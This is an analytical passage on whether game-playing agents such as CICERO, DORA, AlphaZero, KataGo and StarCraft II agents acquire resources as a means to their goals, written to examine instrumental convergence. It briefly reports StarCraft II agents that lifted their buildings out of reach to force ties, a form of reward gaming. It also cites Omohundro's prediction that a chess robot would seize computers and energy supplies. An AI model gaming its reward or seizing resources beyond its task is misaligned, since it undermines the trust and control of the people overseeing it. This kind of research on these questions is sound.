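D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical. AlphaStar's penalty used the same measure. The parameter λ, which is zero or more, sets how much a departure from human play costs. When the other players' moves are held fixed, the best policy gives each action a a probability proportional to

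τ(a) × exp(Q(a) ÷ λ)

where Q(a) is the score the player can expect after taking that action. An action's weight is thus its human probability multiplied by an exponential of its value. In a real game, Q(a) depends on what the others do, so piKL repeats the calculation for all players and averages the results.

Suppose a player can hold its position or attack a supply center. People hold 80 percent of the time and attack 20 percent of the time. Holding leads to an expected score of 0.30 and attacking to 0.34. With λ at 0.1, the weights are

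hold: 0.8 × exp(3.0) ≈ 16.1

attack: 0.2 × exp(3.4) ≈ 6.0

The probability of attacking is 6.0 ÷ 22.1, or 27 percent. The table shows how it changes with λ.

| λ | Probability of attacking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.01 | 93% |

The parameter λ controls how much the player copies people rather than pursuing the score. With a large λ, it does almost exactly what people do, even though attacking scores better, while with a small λ it nearly always attacks.

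CICERO used piKL to predict the other players, and a related rule to choose its own orders. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, it picked the action with the highest value of

expected score + λ × ln τ(a)

with λ set to 0.003, lower than in its predictions of other players. In the example, attacking comes to 0.335 and holding to 0.299, so CICERO would attack. It would do so even if people attacked only once in 10,000 such positions, because that would lower the value of attacking only to 0.312.

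In that last step, human habits had little effect unless two options were almost equally good. They had more effect earlier. An attack that people almost never make might not have been among the plausible orders that CICERO compared. CICERO's value model had also been trained on games that stayed close to human play, so it estimated what a supply center was worth if everyone went on to use and defend it much as people do.

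Jacob and colleagues tested Diplomacy agents without messages, varying λ, which sets how strongly an agent is held to human play. At 0.1, their agent predicted human moves about as accurately as a pure imitation model did, but it scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that model. So two agents can predict human moves about equally well even when one plays much better. The researchers did not report how many centers each agent captured. Counts at several settings would show whether the agents took more centers as λ fell.

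### Can an agent learn Diplomacy without human games?

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without human data or rewards for intermediate events. Its networks started with random parameters, and it learned only by playing against itself.

DORA's first test was a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, with the usual map and requirement of 18 supply centers to win. The reward was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. DORA played 26 games against five highly ranked players, including the top one. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged a score of 73 percent as France, the side that players consider harder. Its overall average was 87 percent, or 78 percent after correcting for luck.

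To win, DORA had to capture at least 14 centers beyond the ones it started with, and it learned to do this without seeing any human captures. This is good evidence that an agent doesn't need human examples to learn to conquer in Diplomacy. It is much weaker evidence that agents acquire resources as a means to some other goal, because holding 18 centers is how a player wins.

DORA also shows that a search method can replace human game records as a source of moves to consider. A Diplomacy player often has more than 10^20 possible sets of orders in a turn, and almost all are useless. In one position from a game against a person, only two sets of orders would dislodge a French army, and an agent choosing at random would find one of them about once in a million tries. DORA looked for new moves by taking orders that already seemed good and changing those of a few neighboring units. In an ablation,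 this method raised its rating from 927 to 1,023, whereas trying random orders raised it only to 956.

Searching this way is harder in StarCraft II. DORA could simulate the exact result of any set of orders before choosing, and one turn of Diplomacy moves the game much closer to its end than one action in StarCraft II does. DORA's success therefore doesn't mean that AlphaStar could have managed without human matches.

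With all seven players, DORA learned a style of play that did not suit human-like opponents. The reward was now a player's share of the score, with draws divided by sum-of-squares. The table shows the average score of one agent playing against six copies of another. An agent as good as its opponents would average 14.3 percent.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
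| DORA | SearchBot, which learned from human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA from the first | 3.2% |

Each agent did badly among players it hadn't trained with, even when they had been trained the same way. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that the game is designed so that no one can win without help, which means players have to form alliances. Without messages, they also have to guess what their allies will do. If two allies each attack and expect the other's support, both attacks fail. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that each training run settled on its own conventions for such situations.

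Agents trained from human games share the conventions of the people they play against. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained an agent called Diplodocus through self-play, with a penalty for departing from human play. In a 200-game tournament against people, its two versions had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. Bakhtin and colleagues note that AlphaStar's developers used the same kind of penalty mainly to help it explore, whereas theirs was meant to help the agent understand and coordinate with people. In Diplomacy, then, an agent may need human games mostly to learn how people cooperate, since it can learn to pursue supply centers from the score.

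Bakhtin and colleagues don't report supply center counts over time, so the scores alone can't show whether DORA expanded faster or more cautiously than people do in the seven-player game.

### Do agents gather in smaller war games?

MicroRTS is a simplified strategy game that researchers use because it takes little computing power to run. Workers harvest resources and carry them to a base, which uses them to make more workers. Resources are also used to build barracks, which produce soldiers. Unlike the supply centers in Diplomacy, harvested resources don't decide the result, so MicroRTS could provide better evidence that agents gather resources as a means to an end.

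But its developers have often rewarded gathering. *Comparing Observation and Action Representations for Deep Reinforcement Learning in μRTS* (2019) describes agents that received 10 points each time a worker harvested resources or returned them to the base, and nothing for anything else. Gathering was the agents' whole goal, so their learning to do it isn't evidence for or against instrumental convergence.

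Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), in *Gym-μRTS*, trained agents to play the full game on a small map. They used no recorded human matches. Their agents played against scripted bots and received these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning | +10 |
| Losing | −10 |
| Harvesting one resource | +1 |
| Producing a worker | +1 |
| Constructing a building | +0.2 |
| Producing a soldier | +4 |
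| Making a valid attack | +1 |

A win earned the same reward as ten harvested resources, but each step of delay reduced a reward's value by 1 percent. A win 500 steps away was therefore worth only about 7 percent as much as one resource harvested immediately. Early in a long match, these agents had a far stronger direct incentive to harvest than to pursue a distant win.

The agents did harvest resources, and the best one won 91 percent of its games against 13 bots, most of them from past competitions. It usually harvested with two workers, sent other workers to attack the enemy base early, and then built soldiers. Some of the other agents learned to harvest with three workers, which Huang and colleagues had not seen in any existing bot.

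The third worker departed from known practice, so copying doesn't explain it. But it isn't good evidence that extra gathering helped. The researchers compared agents that gave orders to one unit at a time with agents that gave orders for the whole map at once. The whole-map agents harvested more effectively and built more barracks and soldiers, which earned them much more shaped reward, but their win-loss results were about the same. The third worker may have been a response to the reward for harvesting.

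Agents trained without records of human games still have some human influence. Huang and colleagues list three sources of human knowledge in their best agents: the reward, a filter that removed illegal actions, and the human-designed scripted bots used as opponents. An agent that trains against bots with working economies has to keep up with them economically or beat them before their armies grow.

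A clearer test would reward only the result, use no human matches, and record how many workers the agent built. Rewarding only the result is difficult even in a game as small as MicroRTS. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) notes that the game's default reward comes only at the end, and that developers often need intermediate rewards to get learning started. Those usually have to reward something that happens early in a match, which in a war game is often gathering resources.

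### Copying a behavior or finding it

Human data can influence an agent in two ways that are easy to confuse. The agent may repeat a behavior simply because people do it, or it may try a behavior because of the data and then keep doing it because it helps it win.

Vinyals and colleagues give an example of why the second can matter. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds a few aircraft and uses them clumsily, it will lose more often, so training will discourage aircraft before the agent has learned to use them well. It is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of correct actions that would make them worthwhile. With human matches, it can learn a complete strategy, then test and improve it.

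A second base presents a similar problem because its benefits come only later. Suppose that after imitation learning, an agent expands early in 30 of 100 matches. It wins 18 of those 30 (60 percent) but only 28 of the other 70 (40 percent). If early expansion causes the difference, training to win will make it more common. The agent first copied early expansion from human games, but it now expands early more often because of its own results. It would have had no such results to learn from if it had never expanded early.

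If the win rates were reversed, training would make early expansion rarer, unless a penalty for departing from human play preserved it. In the piKL example, with λ at 0.1, such a penalty was strong enough that the player still chose the worse option 73 percent of the time because people preferred it. AlphaStar trained under a penalty of this kind throughout, so we can't tell from its expansion at the end of training whether expanding helped it win.

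It would be more informative to look at the ablation agent that began with imitation and then trained to win without the penalty. If it built at least as many bases as the imitation model, training to win probably sustained the habit. If it built fewer, the habit may have been mostly copied. Its short training would still be a limitation, because a habit that does little harm can take a long time to fade.

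Bakhtin and colleagues saw human conventions fade in Diplomacy when they trained an agent by self-play from a starting point learned from human games, with no penalty for changing its policy. The agent became less suited to human-like opponents as self-play continued. Its average score against six copies of SearchBot fell from 36.3 percent after 50,000 updates to 28.4 percent after 300,000. Capturing centers could hardly fade in the same way, because the agent's score depended on it.

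Departures from human practice can also help to separate the two influences. The best-known case is AlphaStar's building of extra workers. This became more common during league training even though a penalty for departing from human play would normally discourage it, so it probably helped the agents in their own league. Copying may still explain why they built workers at all.

Comparing AlphaStar with its own imitation model, not with professionals, shows what training to win added. If that training had made AlphaStar expand later than the people it copied, rather than earlier, that would be equally good evidence that it was responding to results.

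An agent can also match human play without having copied it. Jacob and colleagues found that DORA's preferred order for a unit matched the human player's 29.1 percent of the time, although DORA was trained without human games. People and agents play under the same rules, and often only a few orders make sense.

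## What does AlphaZero's willingness to give up pieces show?

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, and DeepMind gave it no reward for capturing or keeping pieces. It is the cleanest of the four main cases because neither imitation nor direct reward can explain how it treats pieces. It learned to value them much as people do, yet it is known for giving them up.

### What a chess piece is worth

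A player wins at chess by checkmate, which means attacking the opponent's king so that it can't escape. Each side starts with a king and 15 other pieces. Players compare their forces by adding up the point values of their pieces, a total called material. The classical values, which Doggers lists in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, are nine for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn. Material has no effect on the result under the rules, so a player with less of it can still give checkmate.

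In chess, a capture weakens the opponent but adds nothing to the captor's own forces, because the captured piece leaves the board. A player's own material increases only when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes a stronger piece, usually a queen. Accumulating material in chess therefore mostly means keeping one's own pieces and removing the opponent's, unlike in StarCraft II, where players gather minerals. A sacrifice is a deliberate loss of material that the player doesn't immediately win back.

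### How AlphaZero learned

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero the rules and a neural network with random parameters. For any position, the network produces a probability p for each move and a value v, its estimate of the result, where a loss is −1, a draw 0 and a win +1. AlphaZero then played against itself, and after each game training adjusted the network to reduce

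(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the actual result and π(a) is the probability that a search assigned to move a. A further small term discourages large parameters.

AlphaZero could learn that pieces matter from the results of its games. Suppose its network estimates 0.2 for a position in which AlphaZero has an extra bishop, and AlphaZero goes on to win. A win counts as 1, so the error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises the estimate for similar positions. If the side with the extra bishop usually wins, those estimates rise over many games. But if a player gives up a bishop and wins, the estimates for the positions after the sacrifice rise too. Every position is compared with the final result of its game, so a benefit that takes 40 moves to arrive counts in full.

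Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates as likely or good and on moves it has rarely tried. It averages the network's estimates for the positions it reaches. If keeping a bishop leads to positions with an average value of 0.10 and giving it up leads to an average of 0.35, AlphaZero will tend to give it up. The number of pieces affects the comparison only through the network's estimates.

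Stockfish, the chess program AlphaZero played in DeepMind's tests, added up point values its developers had specified for the pieces and scores for features such as mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and king safety. AlphaZero's network instead outputs a single value with no such breakdown, as ChessBase explains.

After nine hours of training and 44 million games, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported in *AlphaZero* that it won 155 games and lost six in a longer match of 1,000 games. A player this strong makes few blunders, so its sacrifices are unlikely to be mistakes.

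### A bishop for a pawn

One of the ten example games that Silver and colleagues published from the 2017 match contains a sacrifice that took more than 20 moves to produce a benefit. AlphaZero played White against Stockfish. Squares are named by column, a to h, and row, 1 to 8, and White starts on rows 1 and 2.

Before move 30, each side had 26 points of material. AlphaZero's bishop then captured a pawn on g6, where another pawn could take it. Stockfish made an even trade of a bishop for a knight, then captured the bishop on g6 with its pawn. AlphaZero had given up a bishop for a pawn and was two points behind.

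Pawns capture diagonally, so Stockfish's pawn had moved from the f column to the g column and no longer blocked AlphaZero's f-pawn. AlphaZero advanced that pawn to f5 on move 32, where Stockfish could have taken it, and to f6 on move 34, where it guarded two squares beside Stockfish's queen. Stockfish's remaining bishop could move to only four squares, and a pawn could capture it on two of them. Four of Stockfish's five pawns couldn't move. The bishop and those four pawns had been just as restricted before the sacrifice, but the pawn on f6 was new. Stockfish spent its next three moves shifting its king back and forth between two squares.

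The players exchanged queens on move 39, with AlphaZero still two points behind. AlphaZero's king then crossed the board, capturing a pawn on move 42 and reaching e7, beside the pawn on f6, on move 51. AlphaZero drew level on material only on the last move of the game, by capturing another pawn. It then had pawns on f6 and g5, two and three steps from becoming queens.

Stockfish was set to resign after rating its position as at least nine pawns worse for ten consecutive moves. If the game ended this way, Stockfish rated its position as lost while still a point ahead on material.

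The table gives the material at three stages and the number of legal moves each side would have had if it had been its turn, which is a simple measure of mobility.

| Stage | AlphaZero's material | Stockfish's material | AlphaZero's legal moves | Stockfish's legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sacrifice | 26 | 26 | 42 | 27 |
| After the pawn reached f6 | 20 | 22 | 29 | 21 |
| Final position | 10 | 10 | 20 | 19 |

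This game shows that AlphaZero could sacrifice a piece for a distant benefit, but not how often it did so. DeepMind chose the ten games, and people tend to choose striking ones. DeepMind later released 210 games from the tests against Stockfish, in which such sacrifices could be counted.

### How did AlphaZero's valuation of pieces develop?

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero again and saved copies of the network during training. The team, which included former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, wanted to know whether a system that had never seen a human game had learned anything like human chess concepts.

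They used probes, like those that Arghal and colleagues later used on a language model in a maze. For each concept, such as material or whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, they computed the correct answer for about 100,000 positions from human games. They then trained a simple formula to predict that answer from the activity in one layer of the network, and tested it on 30,000 other positions. They repeated this for each layer and each copy of the network saved during training, which showed where and when each concept became readable. Many concepts became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps.

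They also estimated what AlphaZero thought each type of piece was worth. For this they didn't look inside the network, but predicted its value for a position from the differences in the numbers of pieces:

predicted value = tanh(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄ + w₅d₅ + b)

Here d₁ to d₅ are one side's surplus of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, w₁ to w₅ are the fitted weights, and b is a constant. The function tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives a value in pawns. After 128,000 steps, these values had come close to the ones in chess books.

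Suppose a pawn's weight is 0.1, a bishop's is 0.3, and b is zero. For a player who has given up a bishop for a pawn, the formula predicts tanh(0.1 − 0.3), or about −0.20. AlphaZero chose such a position in the game against Stockfish, so it presumably rated the position higher than its average piece values would suggest.

In a second analysis, McGrath and colleagues predicted the network's value from six of Stockfish's scores, including material, mobility and king safety, scaled so that their weights could be compared. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), the journal version, reports that material and space were the first to have a detectable influence, after 2,000 training steps. AlphaZero learned most of material's importance between steps 10,000 and 30,000. Mobility, king safety and threats gained substantial weight only from about step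 32,000. As Doggers describes the graph, the weight of material rose, leveled off and then fell as mobility and king safety became more important.

This is consistent with the finding that piece values approached the usual ones. Those values are ratios, so a queen can remain worth about nine pawns while material as a whole matters less.

Before seeing the other results, Kramnik assessed games between the saved copies and found a similar progression. The copy from step 16,000 misjudged exchanges and lost pieces. The one from step 32,000 evaluated material well and won all 100 games between them. The copy from step 64,000 made long-term sacrifices to attack the king, which its predecessor seemed to underestimate, and it won 79 games and lost one. By step 128,000, AlphaZero could sometimes accept such a sacrifice, defend successfully and win with the extra material. So some of the earlier copy's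 sacrifices were probably unsound, and AlphaZero was learning both when to give pieces up and when to keep them.

### What the network actually uses

A concept can predict AlphaZero's evaluations even if the network doesn't use it. For example, a queen can usually move to more squares than a rook, and a rook to more than a bishop. If a network evaluated positions only by mobility, a formula based only on piece counts might therefore still give a queen more weight than a rook and a rook more than a bishop. Including Stockfish's mobility score in the second analysis reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since AlphaZero may assess mobility differently from Stockfish.

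The probes have the same limitation, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, because a probe might detect something that tends to accompany a concept rather than the concept itself. Stockfish's material score also became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. The network may have used the information in earlier layers and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a simple probe can't read.

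McGrath and colleagues discuss a stronger test, altering the network's activity directly, but warn that this could put the network into a state that never occurs in play, so its output would mean little. They also studied the network without the search AlphaZero uses to choose its moves, and long-term sacrifices depend on that search for much of what makes them possible.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) analysed AlphaZero's search as well as its network. They compared the continuation the search selected with worse ones it had explored, and looked for patterns of network activity that were consistently stronger in the selected one. They kept patterns that helped a weaker copy of AlphaZero find the right moves and that seemed more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

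Schut and colleagues then showed examples to four grandmasters who had held world championship titles. The grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 51 new ones afterward. This suggests that people can learn the ideas behind these patterns, but the study was small. The researchers also note that the puzzles may have differed in difficulty, or that the players may have learned only to look for unusual moves.

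A queen's value to AlphaZero can depend on the position of a single pawn. In one puzzle, AlphaZero plays White and moves a bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn to h6, then retreats the bishop. It can later give up its queen, worth nine points, for a bishop and a knight, together worth six. This sacrifice leaves White better with Black's pawn on h6, but would lose if the pawn had not moved there.

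Schut and colleagues describe capturing a piece or maximizing control of the board as "instrumental goals" that serve the final goal of a win or draw. They assume this as part of their method and did not discover it in the network. They also suggest that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material than people do, as a possible explanation for its different style. Their examples fit this explanation, but they did not measure it directly.

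### Is a sacrifice the opposite of acquiring resources?

AlphaZero's training supports part of the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. It began with no preference for keeping pieces and was rewarded only for results, yet its evaluations came to favor the side with more material. Its sacrifices suggest that it valued pieces for what they could do, since an agent with a fixed drive to accumulate material would have kept its bishop on move 30.

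But a sacrifice can also be an investment, like buying a worker in the ten-minute game. Silver and colleagues (2018) describe AlphaZero as giving up material for gains that come only in the long term, which is consistent with this interpretation. In the game against Stockfish, AlphaZero never got ahead on material after the sacrifice, but it was close to turning a pawn into a queen. Games in which it gave checkmate with fewer pieces would be clearer evidence that it wasn't investing in material.

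Evidence against a fixed drive also doesn't tell us much about instrumental convergence, which doesn't require one. AlphaZero doesn't show that trained agents in general avoid such drives, either. Langosco and colleagues' agent trained only in mazes where keys were scarce, and it kept collecting useless keys. By contrast, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself, so it had many chances to learn when an extra piece was useless.

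A more serious objection is that AlphaZero may have been giving up one kind of control to get another. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler, quoted in DeepMind's 2018 announcement, says that AlphaZero maximizes the activity and mobility of its own pieces and minimizes its opponent's. The preface to *Game Changer*, the book he wrote with Natasha Regan, also emphasizes AlphaZero's use of mobility. A player that gives up a bishop to free its other pieces and restrict its opponent's has less material but may have more control.

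Mobility may be a better measure of resources than the point value of the pieces. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, a resource is anything that enlarges the set of actions open to an agent. A bishop trapped behind its own pawns is still worth three points but adds few possible moves.

The game against Stockfish supports only part of this explanation. Between the sacrifice and the pawn's arrival on f6, Stockfish's legal moves fell from 27 to 21, but AlphaZero's fell further, from 42 to 29, so its lead shrank from 15 moves to 8. Counting legal moves is crude, because a move that loses the queen counts as much as one that wins the game, and the exchanges removed pieces from both sides. A better measure might show that AlphaZero gained mobility. Still, in the final position material was level and AlphaZero had only one more legal move than Stockfish, but Stockfish was lost because AlphaZero's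 king and two pawns were on the right squares.

If a resource is anything that improves the chances of winning, including the advantage AlphaZero gains by giving up a piece, then every good player acquires resources by definition. Under that definition, giving up the bishop on move 30 confirms the claim that AlphaZero acquires resources, but keeping it would have too. Arbital's definition has the same weakness when the class of actions is very broad.

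A definition this broad is also less useful as a warning. Omohundro predicted that a chess robot would try to take over computers and energy supplies, which people can list in advance and monitor. People can't work out what to monitor from a prediction that the robot will acquire whatever helps it win.

The alternative is to define "resource" before examining the games. Researchers can compute material, legal moves and Stockfish's scores for mobility and space for every position in the 210 released games. If AlphaZero's advantage in mobility usually grew after a sacrifice, mobility would be a plausible candidate for the resource it was acquiring. If AlphaZero gave up mobility as readily as material, it would not be consistently seeking either.

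One of Schut and colleagues' examples suggests that AlphaZero could also give up advantages other than pieces. Most players in that position would keep attacking the king, but AlphaZero moves its queen away to regroup on the other side of the board. This reduces the immediate pressure and gives the opponent time to respond, yet it is the only plan that preserves White's advantage.

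## What happens when the goal changes and the game stays the same?

Each agent described so far pursued one goal in its game. Changing the goal while keeping the rules the same can show whether agents gather more resources when resources are more useful for the goal, as they should if resources are only a means.

If an agent stops gathering resources once its developers give it a new goal, that suggests gathering was only a means to the old one. It also counts against instrumental convergence, which requires gathering to help with most goals, because gathering doesn't help with the new one. Gathering that continues after the goal changes is better evidence for convergence, provided that the new reward doesn't directly encourage it and the agent isn't just repeating a habit from earlier training.

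Few experiments change only the goal. SearchBot played Diplomacy under a different scoring system from the one it trained on, but it never played the same games under both. OpenAI trained Dota 2 agents with and without a reward for gold, but didn't report how much gold they earned. Experiments in Go come closer to changing only the goal.

### Spare territory in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and they capture each other's stones by surrounding them. At the end, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White, who moves second, gets a bonus called komi, usually 7.5 points. The higher total wins, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by 50. A player who only wants to win therefore gains nothing from territory beyond what they need to win.

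Suppose a player who is ahead can make a quiet move that wins by 1 point 99 percent of the time, or an invasion that wins by 20 points 95 percent of the time. Suppose too that the losses are as large as the wins. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, the quiet move is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 on average and the invasion 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The average margin is about 1 point for the quiet move and 18 for the invasion. An agent that plays only to win gives up the extra territory to cut its risk of losing from 5 percent to 1 percent.

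DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo was known for giving away points near the end of games. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to AlphaGo's reward, which depended only on who won. An agent with such a reward can give up points out of caution. It can also be indifferent to them, because in a nearly decided game a good move and a wasteful one can lead to almost the same chance of winning.

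Morandin and colleagues built a program, also called SAI, that can pursue different goals with the same neural network. For each position, the network predicts the player's lead in points, α, and how certain that lead is, β. The chance of winning if the player received x extra points is then

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

where α here already includes komi. Suppose β is 1 and a wasteful move would reduce a lead of 10 points to 7. The chance of winning falls from 99.995 to 99.91 percent, a difference that a search can easily miss. If the program instead asks how likely it is to win by more than 10 points, it sets x to −10, and the chance falls from 50 to 5 percent. The waste is now obvious.

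The developers could therefore make the program play for a large margin, rather than just to win, by changing the value its search maximized. At the greediest setting, the search treats every position as even, no matter how far ahead the program is, so each point seems to matter. The developers tested three strong networks on a small 9 × 9 board, against themselves and against weaker networks. The table gives the average margin in the games the strong networks won.

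| Strong network's color and opponent | Margin when playing to win | Highest margin among the score-seeking settings |
|---|---|---|
| White, against the weakest network | 7.5 | 31.2 |
| Black, against the weakest network | 17.4 | 29.7 |
| White, against a somewhat stronger network | 8.6 | 22.7 |
| Black, against a somewhat stronger network | 20.2 | 26.8 |

As White, the networks could win by about four times as much as they did when they played only to win. Only the goal had changed, so lack of skill doesn't explain the small margins. Their margin as White was also smaller against the weakest opponent than against their equals, whom they beat by about 10 points. An agent with a fixed tendency to take territory should have taken more from a weaker opponent. As Black, the networks did take more from weaker opponents, so the pattern did not hold for both colors.

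Seeking points made the networks lose more games against good opponents. Against equals, their win rate fell quickly as the settings became greedier, but against the weakest network it barely fell when they played White. Morandin and colleagues then had the program seek points only after its estimated chance of winning passed 50 or 70 percent. Under this rule, it won at least 26.8 percent of its games as Black against equals, compared with 30.0 percent when playing only to win. Its average winning margin rose from 11.1 points to as much as 17. The program had therefore been leaving some territory it could have taken at little risk, which suggests indifference to the margin as well as caution.

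SAI's training helped it to switch goals. Many of its practice games began in the middle of an earlier game, with komi adjusted to make the position even, so the network had to learn how much each point was worth. Training with a single komi does less to teach this, so some of the points that other programs waste may be mistakes. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) uses Go endgame puzzles that can help separate mistakes from indifference to extra points, because an exact solver can calculate the best moves and scores. A program that loses points in these puzzles even when it needs them to win is making mistakes, but if it loses them only when it would win anyway, indifference is the better explanation.

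### A program that wants some of the extra points

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes KataGo, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does but also aims for a larger margin. Its search maximizes the sum of two terms. The first is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second is

c × (2 ÷ π) × arctan((x − x₀) ÷ B)

where x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin KataGo expects when it begins its search, B is the length of the board's side, and c sets how much the margin matters. The arctangent flattens out far from x₀, so a few likely points near the expected result count for more than their share of a large, unlikely gain. In the February 2019 version of the paper, c started at 0.5 and fell to 0.4 and then 0.3 during training.

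In the earlier example, suppose KataGo expects to win by 10 points on a 19 × 19 board. With c at 0.5, the quiet move is worth 0.84 and the invasion 1.03, so KataGo would invade. The next table shows how likely the 20-point win must be for each kind of agent to prefer the invasion to the quiet move.

| What the agent maximizes | Chance of winning that the invasion must offer |
|---|---|
| The chance of winning | More than 99% |
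| KataGo's sum, with c at 0.3 | More than about 91% |
| KataGo's sum, with c at 0.5 | More than about 87% |
| The average margin | More than about 52% |

How much territory these agents take risks to gain depends on how much their goals reward it, as we would expect if territory is a means to those goals. For KataGo, however, extra territory is not just a means, because its developer made the score margin part of its goal. Its larger wins are therefore not evidence that agents acquire more than their goals require.

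Wu added the score term for practical reasons. When one side is almost certain to win, the first term hardly distinguishes between moves, and the program learns little from them. A move that gains points would usually also be good in a closer game, so rewarding it keeps the training data useful. People who study with the program also prefer to see the best moves even after the result is settled. Wu trained a version without the score term and concluded that the term clearly makes learning more efficient. The evidence was mainly playing strength, which doesn't show how much more territory KataGo took because of the term. Wu estimates that KataGo needed about a fifth as much self-play computation as Leela Zero, an open-source program modeled on DeepMind's, to reach a similar professional level, but credits several new techniques together rather than the score term alone.

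A reward for surplus territory helped a program learn to win at a game in which surplus territory doesn't count. OpenAI Five's reward for gold may have helped in the same way. In both cases, the developers rewarded acquisition to improve training, regardless of whether the agent pursued it as a means or an end.

### StarCraft II agents rewarded for resources

Two years before AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) trained simpler agents on the full game of *StarCraft II* with two different rewards. Some agents received +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Others learned to raise the Blizzard score, which players see after a match and which is a running total of their unspent resources, completed upgrades, and surviving units and buildings. Neither group learned from human matches.

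The Blizzard score gives an agent a strong reason to expand its economy. Mining raises the score, and buying a worker leaves it unchanged, because the worker counts for as much as the minerals spent on it. By the measurements given earlier, one of the first 16 workers on a field mines about 590 minerals in ten minutes. Even a worker bought in the last second doesn't lower the score, whereas in the ten-minute coin game a late worker left fewer coins for soldiers.

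Most of the agents let their starting workers go on mining and built no further units or structures. Vinyals and colleagues describe these as trivial strategies that avoid distracting the workers. An untrained agent gives orders almost at random, many of which would pull workers away from the minerals. Learning to leave the workers alone was probably the easiest improvement available, while building a larger economy required a long series of correct orders before it brought any benefit.

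AlphaStar received no reward for minerals, yet it built more workers than professionals usually do. Someone inferring the agents' goals from the size of their economies would have concluded that AlphaStar was the one rewarded for resources. The comparison is crude, because AlphaStar had human examples, a better network and far more training. But it shows that an agent's ability to carry out a plan can affect how much it gathers more than its goal does.

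The agents rewarded for the result did no better and didn't learn to win a single match against the easiest built-in opponent. The most successful one lifted its buildings into the air and out of range, as AlphaStar may have done in a match it had clearly lost. The opponent then often failed to destroy them within the 30-minute limit, so the match ended in a tie, which scored 0 instead of the −1 for a loss.

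Lifting the buildings was a sensible way to pursue this goal for an agent that couldn't fight. Extra minerals would have been little use to it because it had not learned to turn them into an army. Resources help an agent reach its goal only if it can use them, so a weak agent may not gather them even if a strong agent with the same goal would. The two groups' different habits show that the reward affected what they learned, but they don't show how competent players with those goals would behave.

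The same paper introduced seven mini-games, short tasks on small maps, each with its own reward. CollectMineralsAndGas rewards the total resources collected within a time limit. A successful player has to build more workers and expand, so resources are the goal and workers are a means to it. BuildMarines rewards producing marines, a basic type of soldier. A player needs workers and minerals to do this, but neither counts toward the score.

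| Player | Resources collected | Marines built |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 12 | Fewer than 1 |
| Best of many networks with random parameters | 2,318 | 8 |
| Best trained agent | 3,978 | 6 |
| Human novice | 6,880 | 138 |
| Human grandmaster | 7,566 | 133 |

These are averages over repeated attempts, and a different trained agent was best in each task. In CollectMineralsAndGas, only one of the three types of network learned to build workers and send them to mine. It collected 19 percent more than the next best type, but only 58 percent as much as the novice. In BuildMarines, training produced a worse average than picking the best of many random networks. These agents were starting points for other researchers to improve on, and AlphaStar's later success shows that the 2017 results are weak evidence of what learning agents can eventually do in this game.

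Both goals require workers, so the two tasks are a small example of convergence. However, the designers picked both goals, and they restricted the actions in BuildMarines to those needed for producing marines. None of the other five tasks, such as walking to a marked spot or fighting a group of enemies, requires an economy. Gathering helps with two of the seven tasks, but that fraction doesn't extend to all goals, because a different designer could have chosen seven tasks that all require gathering or none that do. Arbital's definition has the same difficulty, since whether something helps with "the great majority" of goals depends on which goals are in the set.

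Some goals would make mining pointless. Suppose an agent were rewarded for ending a match with as few minerals as possible. It could achieve this by spending its few starting minerals on a worker and ordering every worker to stand still. If it began with 100,000 minerals instead, it would have to build production buildings and perhaps new bases just to spend them in time. An observer might mistakenly conclude that it was expanding to collect more minerals.

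### Pieces under different rules

AlphaZero can learn a changed version of chess as easily as the ordinary one. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained it from scratch on nine variants and estimated what the pieces were worth in each. They used 10,000 games per variant and a formula like McGrath and colleagues', but theirs predicted game results rather than the network's evaluations.

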